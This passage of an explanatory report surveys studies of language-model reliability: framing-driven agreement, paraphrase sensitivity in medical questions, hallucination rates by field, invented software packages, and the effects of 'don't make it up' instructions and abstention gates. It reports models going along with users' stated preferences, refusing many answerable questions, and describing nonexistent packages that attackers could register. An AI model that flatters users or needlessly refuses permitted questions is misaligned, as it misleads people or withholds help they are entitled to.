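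Adding "right?" to a question raised agreement in two older models, by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 in Claude 3 Haiku, but lowered it in two newer ones, by 28 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more than they did with the neutral question, by 24 points on average. Many newer models seem to resist "right?" but still go along with a preference that the user states outright.

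The choice of neutral question also affected the results. The models said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time, but only 31% when the question named both Luna and the alternative, Willow. Compared with the 71% baseline, "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 81 models and raised it in none. Compared with the 31% baseline, it lowered agreement in 14 and raised it in 12. Whether a model appears to resist flattery or give in to it therefore depends partly on which wording the researchers treated as neutral. Parikh's questions have no correct answers, so they don't measure how often hints cause errors.

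### Opposite questions about the same medical evidence

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested framing on questions that have evidence behind them. It used 368 Cochrane reviews, which summarise clinical trials of a treatment. For each review, the models received the abstracts of the trials it covered, about five on average, so they always had the same evidence and did not have to search for it.

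The researchers put each treatment and condition into 16 pairs of question templates, one positive and one negative, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?", or "My friend said X worked great for Y. Will it work for me too?" and its opposite. Twelve of the pairs were single questions and four formed a conversation. Adding 726 pairs in plain language brought the total to 6,614 pairs. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, two versions of Llama and two small medical models.

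Gemini 2.5 Flash read each answer and labeled the treatment's reported effect on the medical outcome as an increase, a decrease, no change or uncertain. Two answers agreed if they got the same label. As a baseline, Yun and colleagues asked each model the positive question twice.

| Questions | Same question twice | Opposed framings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 technical pairs | 76.2% | 72.0% | 4.2 |
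| Single questions | 75.4% | 72.4% | 3.0 |
| Conversations | 78.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Technical terms, for comparison with plain language | 76.1% | 71.5% | 4.6 |
| Plain language | 75.5% | 71.9% | 3.6 |

Framing lowered agreement in all eight models, even though the evidence was identical. Good sources therefore do not stop the user's expectations from influencing a model's conclusion. In other respects, such as which trials they cited, answers to opposed questions were almost as similar as two answers to the same question.

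But most of the disagreement appeared even without rewording. Pairs of questions with opposite framing produced different conclusions 28.0% of the time, and the same question asked twice did so 23.8% of the time, about 85% as often. A patient who asks once and gets a clear answer can't tell that asking again might have produced a different one.

Several things could explain such a high baseline. The models ran at their default temperatures, so chance affected every answer. Many trials are inconclusive, and a model might reasonably call the same evidence uncertain once and weakly positive the next time. Those answers count as disagreement even though they don't contradict each other. The judge also made mistakes. On a related but harder test it chose the right label 66.7% of the time, and nobody systematically checked its labels in this experiment. The models' real consistency is probably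 somewhat higher than 76%.

Some of the 4.2-point difference may arise because negative questions get more variable answers. The researchers couldn't check this because they never asked the same negative question twice. A few of the question pairs also aren't true opposites. A model can fairly report different findings when asked for studies showing that a drug is good for asthma than when asked for studies showing that it is harmful. These pairs can't account for the whole effect, since it was largest for questions that simply asked how effective or ineffective a treatment is.

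The conversations began with that question. The user then mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, asked for confirmation ("that's safe right?"), and finally thanked the model for its advice and announced a decision. The gap between framed and repeated conversations generally widened with each message, except with GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models. By the last message, the user was no longer asking anything, and the model could disagree only by contradicting advice that the user attributed to it.

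Plain language did not significantly change consistency or the size of the framing effect. One plain version replaced "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy" for "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "treatment after surgery" for "womb cancer". This result is encouraging but narrow, because it covers only two question types with clean spelling, and lay users differ from experts in more than vocabulary. The fixed abstracts probably helped too, since a system that searches for its own evidence might retrieve different trials for the plain question.

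### Rephrased clinical cases

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini reword the cases in 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets. It rewrote each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, reordering sentences or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three programs then checked that the original and the new version each implied the other, and two language models and a clinician reviewed the versions that remained. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,761 passed.

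In tests of 16 open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed a model's answer on average. For 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right with at least one wording and wrong with another. Rephrasing the question itself and switching to everyday terms were among the most disruptive changes, while changing abbreviations did less harm. The models' confidence moved by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average, so it was a poor indicator that an answer was unstable.

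Steadiness alone is a poor guide to quality. On the harder dataset, Qwen2.5 1.5B was the steadiest model but got only 29% of the original questions right, so much of its steadiness came from being wrong in every wording. Qwen3 8B Biomedical was the most accurate, at 72%, but also the least steady, and its answers to 37% of questions changed between right and wrong depending on the wording.

Alkaeed and colleagues took the answer letter with the highest probability, so their study had no random variation, unlike the one by Yun and colleagues. Hua and colleagues found that this kind of scoring exaggerates sensitivity. Alkaeed and colleagues also ran the models in compressed form. When they retested eight of them without compression, the share of unstable questions for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20% to 12% on one dataset but stayed at 26% on the other. The range of 15% to 37% is therefore a weak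 guide to larger models that write out full answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested nine models that read chest X-rays on 92,856 paraphrases of yes-or-no questions and found that 3% to 37% of paraphrases changed the answer. MedGemma 27B changed its answer for 9.4% of paraphrases of questions about whether a condition was present, and it gave the same answer 85% of the time when the X-ray was replaced with a blank grey image. For the smaller MedGemma 4B, the figures were 18.2% and 66.4%. The larger model was probably more consistent partly because it answered from the text of the question and made little use of the image.

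Real patients also write with emotion and make typing errors. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues tested such differences in *The medium is the message* (2025). According to Yun and colleagues, changes in tone, sentence structure and demographic details shifted the models' treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. These changes should not alter the treatment a patient needs, unless a demographic detail is medically relevant. To judge how much of the shift comes from the wording, one also needs to know how often a model changes its advice when given the same message twice.

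### Averaging, normalising and testing

One remedy is to ask the question in several wordings and take the majority answer. If each of five wordings has an independent 80% chance of a correct answer, the majority is right about 94% of the time. With a 40% chance, however, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, so voting makes a model more consistent without necessarily making it more accurate. Real errors are also less independent than this. Voting cannot help if the model misreads the same clause in every wording, or if every paraphrase keeps the user's hint. It may be more useful to treat disagreement between wordings as a reason to abstain or check the source, though this still requires running the model several times.

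Another approach is to rewrite each question into a standard form before the model answers it. A system could turn both "Does X work?" and "Does X not work?" into "What do these trials show about X?" This should work well against framing, but the benefit is limited. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, making the two questions identical should raise agreement only from 72.0% to about 76.2%, the rate the models reached when a question was repeated. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that normalising prompts reduced flips by 21%. If that reduction is relative, it would lower a flip rate of 13% to about 10%.

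Rewriting a question can also introduce errors. Even with strict instructions to preserve every clinical fact, GPT-4o-mini produced rewordings that failed Alkaeed and colleagues' checks 12% of the time, though some of those failures were probably harmless. Dropping the "no" from "no chest pain" does more damage than leaving a question awkwardly worded. The standard wording may also be poor. Parikh's three neutral questions produced agreement rates from 31% to 71%, which suggests that there may be no neutral wording to standardise on.

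Testing a model on sets of paraphrases shows developers and buyers how much its accuracy depends on wording, though it doesn't make the model steadier. A useful test reports worst-case accuracy alongside the average and repeats each wording to distinguish sensitivity from chance variation. It should also check whether the answers change when the evidence is removed, since a model that ignores its documents can be perfectly consistent. The wordings need to change from time to time. A test that used only "right?" would rate many of the newest models in Parikh's study as resistant to hints, although nearly all of them agreed more once the user had stated a preference.

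## How error rates change between fields and users

A model that answers a contract question correctly however it is worded may still do badly on questions about drug doses or software. Its training text covered some fields far better than others, and the people who ask questions also differ from field to field.

### What differs between fields

Models tend to guess at facts that were rare in their training text, so they make more errors in fields that the text covered thinly. Coverage also varies within a field. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) found different rates of invented references across ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. A single expert chose the topics, so the pattern is only a hypothesis.

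Specialist terms are easy to misread when they look like ordinary words. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, and a model that follows the everyday sense will misread a clause that uses the term. Drug names are unfamiliar and easy to mix up, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine.

Facts also go out of date at different speeds. Anatomy hardly changes, but tax thresholds can change every year and a popular software package every few weeks. A model without search may confidently give an old threshold. Law and medical services differ between countries, and users often don't say where they are. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a model told someone in Britain to call the Australian emergency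 number and part of an American phone number.

In some fields an invented item is hard to tell from a real one. An American case citation typically gives the parties' names, a volume, an abbreviation and a page number, and a model can produce all of these for a case that doesn't exist. Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, mostly have names ending in "-olol", so an invented name with that ending looks genuine. Software package names are often ordinary words joined by hyphens. Trying to install a package that doesn't exist will usually fail, but a false citation can stay in a document until somebody looks it up.

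### One model in four fields

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on law, academic research, medical guidelines and coding. Each conversation opens with one of 950 questions, and another model then asks two follow-ups. The tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judging program looks up the sources, reads the full text where it can, and checks up to five claims from each reply. In a trial on research answers, the program matched the consensus of two human annotators on about 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

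The table gives hallucination rates for two models. For law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that failed. For coding, it is the share of replies with at least one invented package, import or function call, so it can't be compared with the other three.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
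| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

The rates are high partly because the standard is strict. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 74% doesn't mean that 74% of the medical statements were false.

Without search, both models failed about twice as often on medicine and research questions as on law questions, possibly because the medicine and research questions needed rarer facts. Many of the legal questions were bar exam problems or similar questions about general rules, while the medical questions came from individual guidelines and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. The difference in failure rates therefore doesn't show that law is the easier field.

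If missing facts cause most of the difference between fields, a search that supplies them should shrink it, and the results are consistent with this. With search, the gap between the best and worst of the three claim-based fields fell from 41 points to 4 for Claude and from 42 to 17 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's error rate in law rose by two points with search, but changing the model's reasoning effort moved it by more than that, in no consistent direction.

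Search helped the models find real sources more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On the research questions, it cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Even with search, the cited source failed to support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved, a limitation that matters most in academic research. They suggest that Claude did better because it cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers.

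In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about art, geography, history, research and science that didn't require long, cited answers. They found no clear difference in error rates between fields. Obscure but real paintings and papers led to more false answers than invented ones did. They think this is because an obscure work, unlike an invented one, leaves some trace in the training data, which gives a guess some chance of being right. With 50 questions in each category, the experiment could detect only large differences, and it didn't include law or medicine. It still suggests that a fact's rarity affects error rates more than its subject does.

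The effect of a longer conversation also depended on the field. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose with each turn, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions narrowed to a single function or bug.

The best model can also change with the field. AA-Omniscience covers six fields, of which business is the closest to finance. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis found that the top models across the six fields came from three developers. Its comparison scales scores within each field, so it shows which model did best on business questions but not whether business is harder than law.

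### Impossible requests and invented packages

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 flawed programming requests. Some were impossible in theory, such as using a fixed amount of memory to count exactly how many different items appear in a stream of data, however many there are. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as the JavaScript package dotenv-vault-lite (packages are ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry). Writing the code anyway counted as a hallucination, even if the model warned that there might be a problem.

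The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests that had no solution and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that did have a solution, so they were not cautious in general. Larger models did better, but the improvement was much greater on theory than on invented names.

| Size of model (billions of weights) | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
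|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can learn from a textbook that no program solves a certain problem and apply that rule to a new request, but no text lists all the packages that nobody has written. To detect that a package name is missing from the registry, a model would need nearly complete information about the registry, which changes every day.

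The models described nonexistent packages in convincing detail. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, gave installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip for dotenv-vault-lite. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate overall, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for programmers to install the package.

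Rates also differed between registries, at 94% for invented JavaScript packages, 63% for Python and 33% for Java. These figures are rough because each category had only 6 to 20 requests and the invented names weren't the same. The smaller models also ran in compressed form, which may explain some of the difference between the size groups.

These results seem to conflict with HalluHard, where models abstained more often on invented items than on obscure real ones. The form of the request may explain the difference. Someone who asks about an unknown painting is asking for a fact, while someone who says "add this package" implies that the package exists. Dasu and colleagues also found that hallucination rates varied with how requests were framed. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests framed as examples for internal documentation and 43% of those from someone learning the language. Each request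 had only one framing, so other differences between the requests may have contributed. The two studies also used mostly different models.

Programmers can catch many invented packages by looking up each name in the registry, but 43% of the hallucinations used only real code and made a false claim about what it did. A name can also belong to an unrelated package. One model recommended pywfm for reading oscilloscope files, but pywfm is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

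### Prompts that fail on a specialist model

A developer might try to reduce errors in a difficult field by using a model trained for it and prompts that worked elsewhere. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical model from Google. The test used 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

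| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 47.6% |
| Reason step by step | 41.9% |
| Three worked examples, then answer directly | 35.7% |
| Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning | 40.8% |

Step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, and worked examples lowered it by 11.9. With the examples, the model chose option A for 76% of the questions, although A was correct for only 32%. It seems to have learned to favor a letter without learning any useful medical pattern.

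The result for step-by-step reasoning is less certain. Sadanandan and Behzadan limited each reply to 256 tokens, and their software took the first valid letter as the answer. In one published example, the reply began by discussing option A, ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, and was recorded as A. The limit may have caused many such errors, because most of the replies they analysed were long. They argue that the software rarely failed to find an answer letter, but that count would not include cases where it found the wrong one.

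They also report that reordering the options changed 59% of answers, and that a random shuffle cut accuracy to 27.3%. This is hard to reconcile with a separate test on 1,000 of the questions, in which four different orders gave an average accuracy of 45.1%, close to the original score.

The experiment had no general model for comparison, so it can't show that medical training caused the losses. Developers still have reason to test a familiar prompt on the specialist model before relying on it. The best method skipped the written reply and took whichever of the four answer letters had the highest probability. This raised accuracy to 51.8%, so some of the model's errors came from how it wrote its answers or how the software read them.

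### The same model with a different user

Bean and colleagues tested how well members of the public make medical decisions when they use a model. They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms described in one of ten written scenarios. The participants had to name relevant medical conditions and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

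When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

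The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, often because the user had left out a symptom. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two users described a suspected brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to get emergency care.

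The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. Naming one correct condition was enough to succeed, and participants listed only 1.3 on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances. The participants weren't really ill, and the data come from August to October 2024, so the models are old and newer ones may ask better questions. Exam scores can't show whether they do, because scores above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions sometimes went with success rates below 20% among users. Models playing patients were no substitute for people either. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did badly on different scenarios than people did.

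A working link is weak evidence that a model's answer is right. In the 2025 study SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues tested whether the sources that models cited supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, valid links did not guarantee full support, even when the models used retrieval. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (2026) reports that only 49.34% of the model's citations for orthopaedic guidelines had entirely correct bibliographic details. Minor typing errors counted as failures, so the share of invented citations may be far below half. But the graders didn't check whether the papers supported the advice, so at most 49.34% of the citations were entirely correct and also supported it. A surgeon can open a cited paper and judge it, but a patient may lack both the access and the training to do so.

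### What a buyer can infer from a score in another field

Large differences between models probably carry over from one field to another. In HalluHard, GPT-5-nano did much worse than GPT-5.2 in all four fields. Small differences may not carry over. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated less than Claude Opus 4.5 on law but more on coding.

The error rate is even less likely to carry over, because it depends on how much the model knows about the field. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5, since replaced, got 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience right and had a hallucination rate of 86% on the rest, so about 37% of all its responses were wrong. In a field where it knew only 30% of the answers, the same hallucination rate would make 60% of its responses wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, which had a hallucination rate of 36%, would be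 wrong on 25% of the questions if it also knew only 30% of the answers. These estimates assume that a model's tendency to guess is the same across fields, which a buyer would have to check.

Public tests can also miss recent changes in a field. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions depended on facts first published in 2025, the year the test came out. HalluHard's research papers and medical guidelines all date from 2023 or earlier, so that the models could have seen them in training. A good score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows this year's tax rules.

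A buyer therefore needs a test built from their own work. If Harrow wanted a model for its contracts, it could collect real questions from its managers, in their own words, and have a lawyer write the answers. Some questions should have no answer in the documents. Others should involve traps common in the field, such as an outdated price list or a rule from another country. The lawyer should check that each clause the model cites exists and supports the claim.

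The test also has to be large enough. If a model gets 10 of 200 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. Even with no errors in 200 questions, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Those figures apply only to questions like the ones in the test, so Harrow would need a new sample if it started using the model for insurance claims.

If the public will use the system, the test should include members of the public. The buyer should record what these participants decide to do after the conversation, since a correct suggestion helps only if the user acts on it.

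## What happens when a model is told not to make things up

The simplest remedy for hallucination is an instruction in the prompt. Harrow's manager could write, "Answer only from the contract, and if the answer isn't there, say so." This needs no extra software and works with any model. It usually reduces fabrication, but it can also make the model decline questions whose answers are in the document.

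### Moving the threshold

Suppose a model scores its best answer to each question by how well the text supports it, and gives that answer only if the score is above some threshold. Real models are more complicated, but a higher threshold explains most of what changes when they are told not to make things up.

Harrow's fee for leaving early might score 0.4, because Schedule 4 describes it in unfamiliar language. A discount for early payment, which the contract doesn't offer, might score 0.5, because many contracts have one. With a threshold of 0.3, the model reports the fee but also invents the discount, and with a threshold of 0.6, it leaves out both. No threshold gets both right, since the false answer scores higher than the true one. To get both right, the model would have to get better at telling supported answers from unsupported ones.

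Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, measured the two things separately. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors. They gave five models the SimpleQA questions under four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), ranging from bold to cautious.

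Between the boldest and most cautious runs, the refusal rate rose by an average of 98% of its mean level, and the index by 7%. The 7% average understates how much the index moved in individual models, because it rose in three and fell in two. For Gemma-3-12B, it moved by 42%. Still, in every model the refusal rate moved nearly four times as much as the index, or more. Cautious prompts mostly changed how often the models declined to answer, and did much less to improve which questions they declined.

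The index was also lower in the cases that matter most for an instruction to use only the supplied text. It averaged 0.48 on questions that models had to answer from memory, 0.32 on a test that included texts without the answer, and 0.24 on a test that included texts that contradicted themselves. Half the questions in the last two tests were memory questions, so their averages don't isolate the effect of the texts.

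A lower hallucination rate is weak evidence that an instruction has made a model better at withholding wrong answers in particular. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the rate. If a model answers every question and gets 20% wrong, discarding half its answers at random cuts the false answers to 10% of questions, but 20% of the remaining answers are still wrong. They recommend reporting both coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

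### Invented facts in Balzac's novels

*Not All Needles Are Found*, a study published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a "Don't Make It Up" instruction on long inputs. The researchers planted invented facts in text from *La Comédie humaine*, Honoré de Balzac's cycle of novels, and questioned four inexpensive models with and without the instruction. They used ten input lengths, from 10,000 tokens up to each model's limit (a million for some), and placed the facts at ten depths in the text.

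The study separately scored extraction (reporting a planted fact), inference (drawing a conclusion from it) and faithfulness (not inventing anything). At full context length, the instruction raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness score from 73% to 90%, but lowered its extraction score from 89% to 72% and its inference score from 88% to 68%. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku hardly changed.

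ChatGPT-5-mini's extraction failures appeared once the input exceeded about 60% of the model's limit, and were concentrated in the last 60% of the text. The researchers suggest that long inputs weaken the model's internal representation of a fact until it no longer meets the stricter standard. This is consistent with the threshold explanation, and attention dilution would weaken the representation in this way, but the researchers did not examine the internals of any of the models.

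### Scattered and clustered facts

In a second experiment, the researchers spread several facts through the text in nine statistical patterns, some evenly spaced and others concentrated near the start or in the middle. Every test used text at the model's maximum length. The table averages the published results over the nine patterns. In each cell, the left figure is without the instruction and the right figure is with it.

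| Model | Extraction | Inference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% → 81% | 88% → 89% | 94% → 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% → 89% | 79% → 76% | 96% → 99% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 72% → 49% | 74% → 54% | 70% → 91% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 34% → 31% | 18% → 12% | 83% → 93% |

Telling the models not to make things up barely reduced Gemini's performance. DeepSeek's extraction score fell 9 points while its faithfulness score rose only 3, a poor tradeoff. Claude's main problem was extracting information from the text, with or without the instruction.

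ChatGPT-5-mini's averages obscure large differences between patterns. With the instruction, the model scored zero on both extraction and inference in three of the nine patterns, and 100% on faithfulness in the same three. A model that declined to answer every question would get the same scores. In the other six patterns, its extraction score fell from 88% to 73%, close to the drop in the first experiment.

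Two of the three patterns, the normal and the Lorentzian, cluster facts around the middle of the text. The researchers blame the instruction for both collapses and suggest that a safety filter may have treated the dense cluster as noise. But in the Lorentzian pattern the model already scored zero without the instruction, so the instruction can't have caused that failure. In the normal pattern and a lopsided one called the flipped Rayleigh, both scores fell from 60% to zero with the instruction. Models' familiar difficulty with material in the middle of an input seems a likelier starting point than a filter, with the instruction then turning uncertain answers into refusals.

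The paper calls the failure "distributional collapse" and defines it as a loss of performance when facts are dispersed. This definition fits ChatGPT-5-mini poorly, since the model extracted every fact when the facts were evenly spread and did worst when they were bunched together.

Each score in each pattern rests on only ten questions, and a single model judged the answers. A fall from six correct answers to none is unlikely to be chance if the ten answers are independent, but they probably aren't. Extraction and inference scores fell to zero together each time, which suggests that a single blanket refusal caused each collapse. The researchers did not test significance thoroughly, and all four models now have successors. The results show that the instruction can do serious damage, but they don't establish how often this happens.

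### What a missed answer costs

With ChatGPT-5-mini at full length, the instruction prevented 17 fabrications per 100 unanswerable questions but lost 17 correct answers per 100 answerable ones. At those rates, if users ask 1,000 questions and 10% have no answer in the document, the instruction prevents 17 fabrications and loses 153 correct answers. In that case, it is worth using only if a fabrication is more than nine times as harmful as a missed answer.

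Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, f the fall in the fabrication rate on those questions, and m the fall in the rate of correct answers on the rest. In general, the instruction is worth using if a fabrication is more than (1 − u)m / (uf) times as bad as a missed answer. If half the questions were unanswerable, the break-even ratio above would drop from nine to one. With u at 10% and the results for scattered facts, the ratio is about 3 for Claude and 24 for DeepSeek, though each of these depends on a change of only three answers in 90.

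The calculation treats the faithfulness questions as unanswerable. The study supports this reading by warning that a high score may mean only that a model refused to answer, not that it verified the information was missing. The calculation also does not credit a stricter model for the wrong answers it may avoid by declining some answerable questions.

How much harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, note that a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol would lead an orthodontist to do very different things, yet a simple count weights them equally. The harm from missed answers varies just as much. If the model replies that it could not find the notice period, Harrow's manager can look for it himself. But if it replies that the contract contains no fee for leaving, he may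 give notice and owe three months' charges. The second reply looks like a refusal but makes a false claim about the contract. The instruction should therefore specify the reply "I could not find this" rather than "The contract does not say".

Some models decline far too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their source texts, some so badly that a model should decline and others so slightly that it should still answer. On the short-answer version, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered, which would not show up in a score that counted only missed refusals. Every question it should have answered had a small flaw, and the prompt listed specific refusal codes, so the refusal rate for answerable questions on clean documents is probably lower.

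Needless refusals may also wear out users' patience. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) starts from the premise that people may read an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as incompetence. If that is right, a manager who gets too many refusals may stop asking or switch to a less careful tool.

### Adding a gate outside the model

An instruction relies on the model to judge its own evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared this with an abstention gate, a separate program that blocks an answer if it looks poorly supported. The gate combines three signals, each between 0 and 1:

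S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase. C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions, 10 of them answerable. The other 40 had no answer in the text, had contradictory sources, came with related but insufficient text, or pressed the model to answer confidently anyway. The table shows hallucinations as a share of all 50 questions.

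| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The gate did worst on contradictory sources, where it let through false answers to seven of the ten questions with both GPT-4o models. The models kept answering from the same source, so their answers were consistent and used words from the text. Even the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26) give a score of about 0.54, which passes.

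With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini needlessly declined one of the ten answerable questions (10%), whereas the gate alone blocked none. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Combining the two methods doesn't remove the needless refusal, because either one can block an answer.

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms, but for the two better models the instruction alone did as well as the combination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the combination prevented one more hallucination in 50 than the instruction alone. The combination needs about 22 model calls per question.

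The gate looked more useful in a second test, which gave the models 100 questions and no text. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained as instructed on only 62 questions, and the gate raised this to 100. But with no text, C is always zero, which pushes every answer towards the blocking threshold. The test also counted true answers from memory as hallucinations. It still shows that a gate can enforce a rule that a weak model does not always follow. All three models are old, and Hintsanen tried only one wording of the instruction.

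Another advantage of a gate is that its operator can adjust the threshold directly. Better signals also help it withhold fewer correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold, 59% of those withheld were wrong. When they instead sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, 85% of those withheld were wrong.

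Some checks need no extra model calls. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system that puts all the figures the model should use in the prompt and instructs it to add nothing. A filter then rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The same filter would catch "30 days" if that number appeared nowhere in Harrow's contract. It would miss the error if clause 20 gave 30 days to pay an invoice, because it doesn't check what a number refers to.

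### Using and testing the instruction

The instruction is worth trying first when many questions will have no answer in the documents, when a fabrication would do much more harm than a missed answer, and when users can easily search the source themselves. It suits a lawyer who will check the contract anyway. It is riskier when the user will take "not found" to mean that the document doesn't contain the answer, or when the model already struggles with the length of the input. In those cases, shortening the input or having the model copy out the relevant text before it answers may help more.

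Developers who rely on the instruction should keep it in every prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained with a refusal instruction in half its prompts scored zero on unanswerable questions without that instruction. *I-CALM* (2026) studies a softer option, which is to state in the prompt what a right, wrong or withheld answer is worth. Other experiments found that models follow such scoring rules poorly, so this wording also needs testing.

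To test the instruction, Harrow could reuse 100 answerable questions from its managers and make an unanswerable copy of each by deleting the relevant clause and any other passage that gives the answer away. It should leave the rest of the contract at full length and include clauses from the middle and end. Adding a few contracts with two conflicting clauses would also be useful. In the multi-document version of RefusalBench, the best model declined for the right reason only 47.4% of the time.

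Harrow would then run every question several times with the instruction and several times without it, and try more than one wording. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) recommends reporting accuracy on answered questions together with coverage and the rate of wrong answers given. Harrow should also record results separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, because the break-even formula uses both. With 100 questions of each kind, a fall in extraction from 89% to 72% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A test of that size could detect a loss as severe as ChatGPT-5-mini's, but detecting a five-point loss would require a much larger one.

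## How retrieval grounding works, from search to cited answer

Telling a model to answer only from the documents doesn't help unless the right ones are in the prompt. Harrow's manager can paste in his one contract, but a hospital with hundreds of guidelines needs software to find the relevant text for each question. Retrieval grounding does this.

### One question about a guideline

In an invented example, a hospital has 400 clinical guidelines, and a nurse asks, "When should a patient with poor kidney function stop apixaban before a hip replacement?" Apixaban prevents blood clots, so it raises the risk of bleeding during an operation. Under section 3 of one guideline, patients stop apixaban 48 hours before major surgery. Section 6, four pages later, has the heading "Renal impairment" and the sentence "Extend each interval by 24 hours." The correct answer is therefore 72 hours. (The figures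 are invented too, and are not medical advice.)

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
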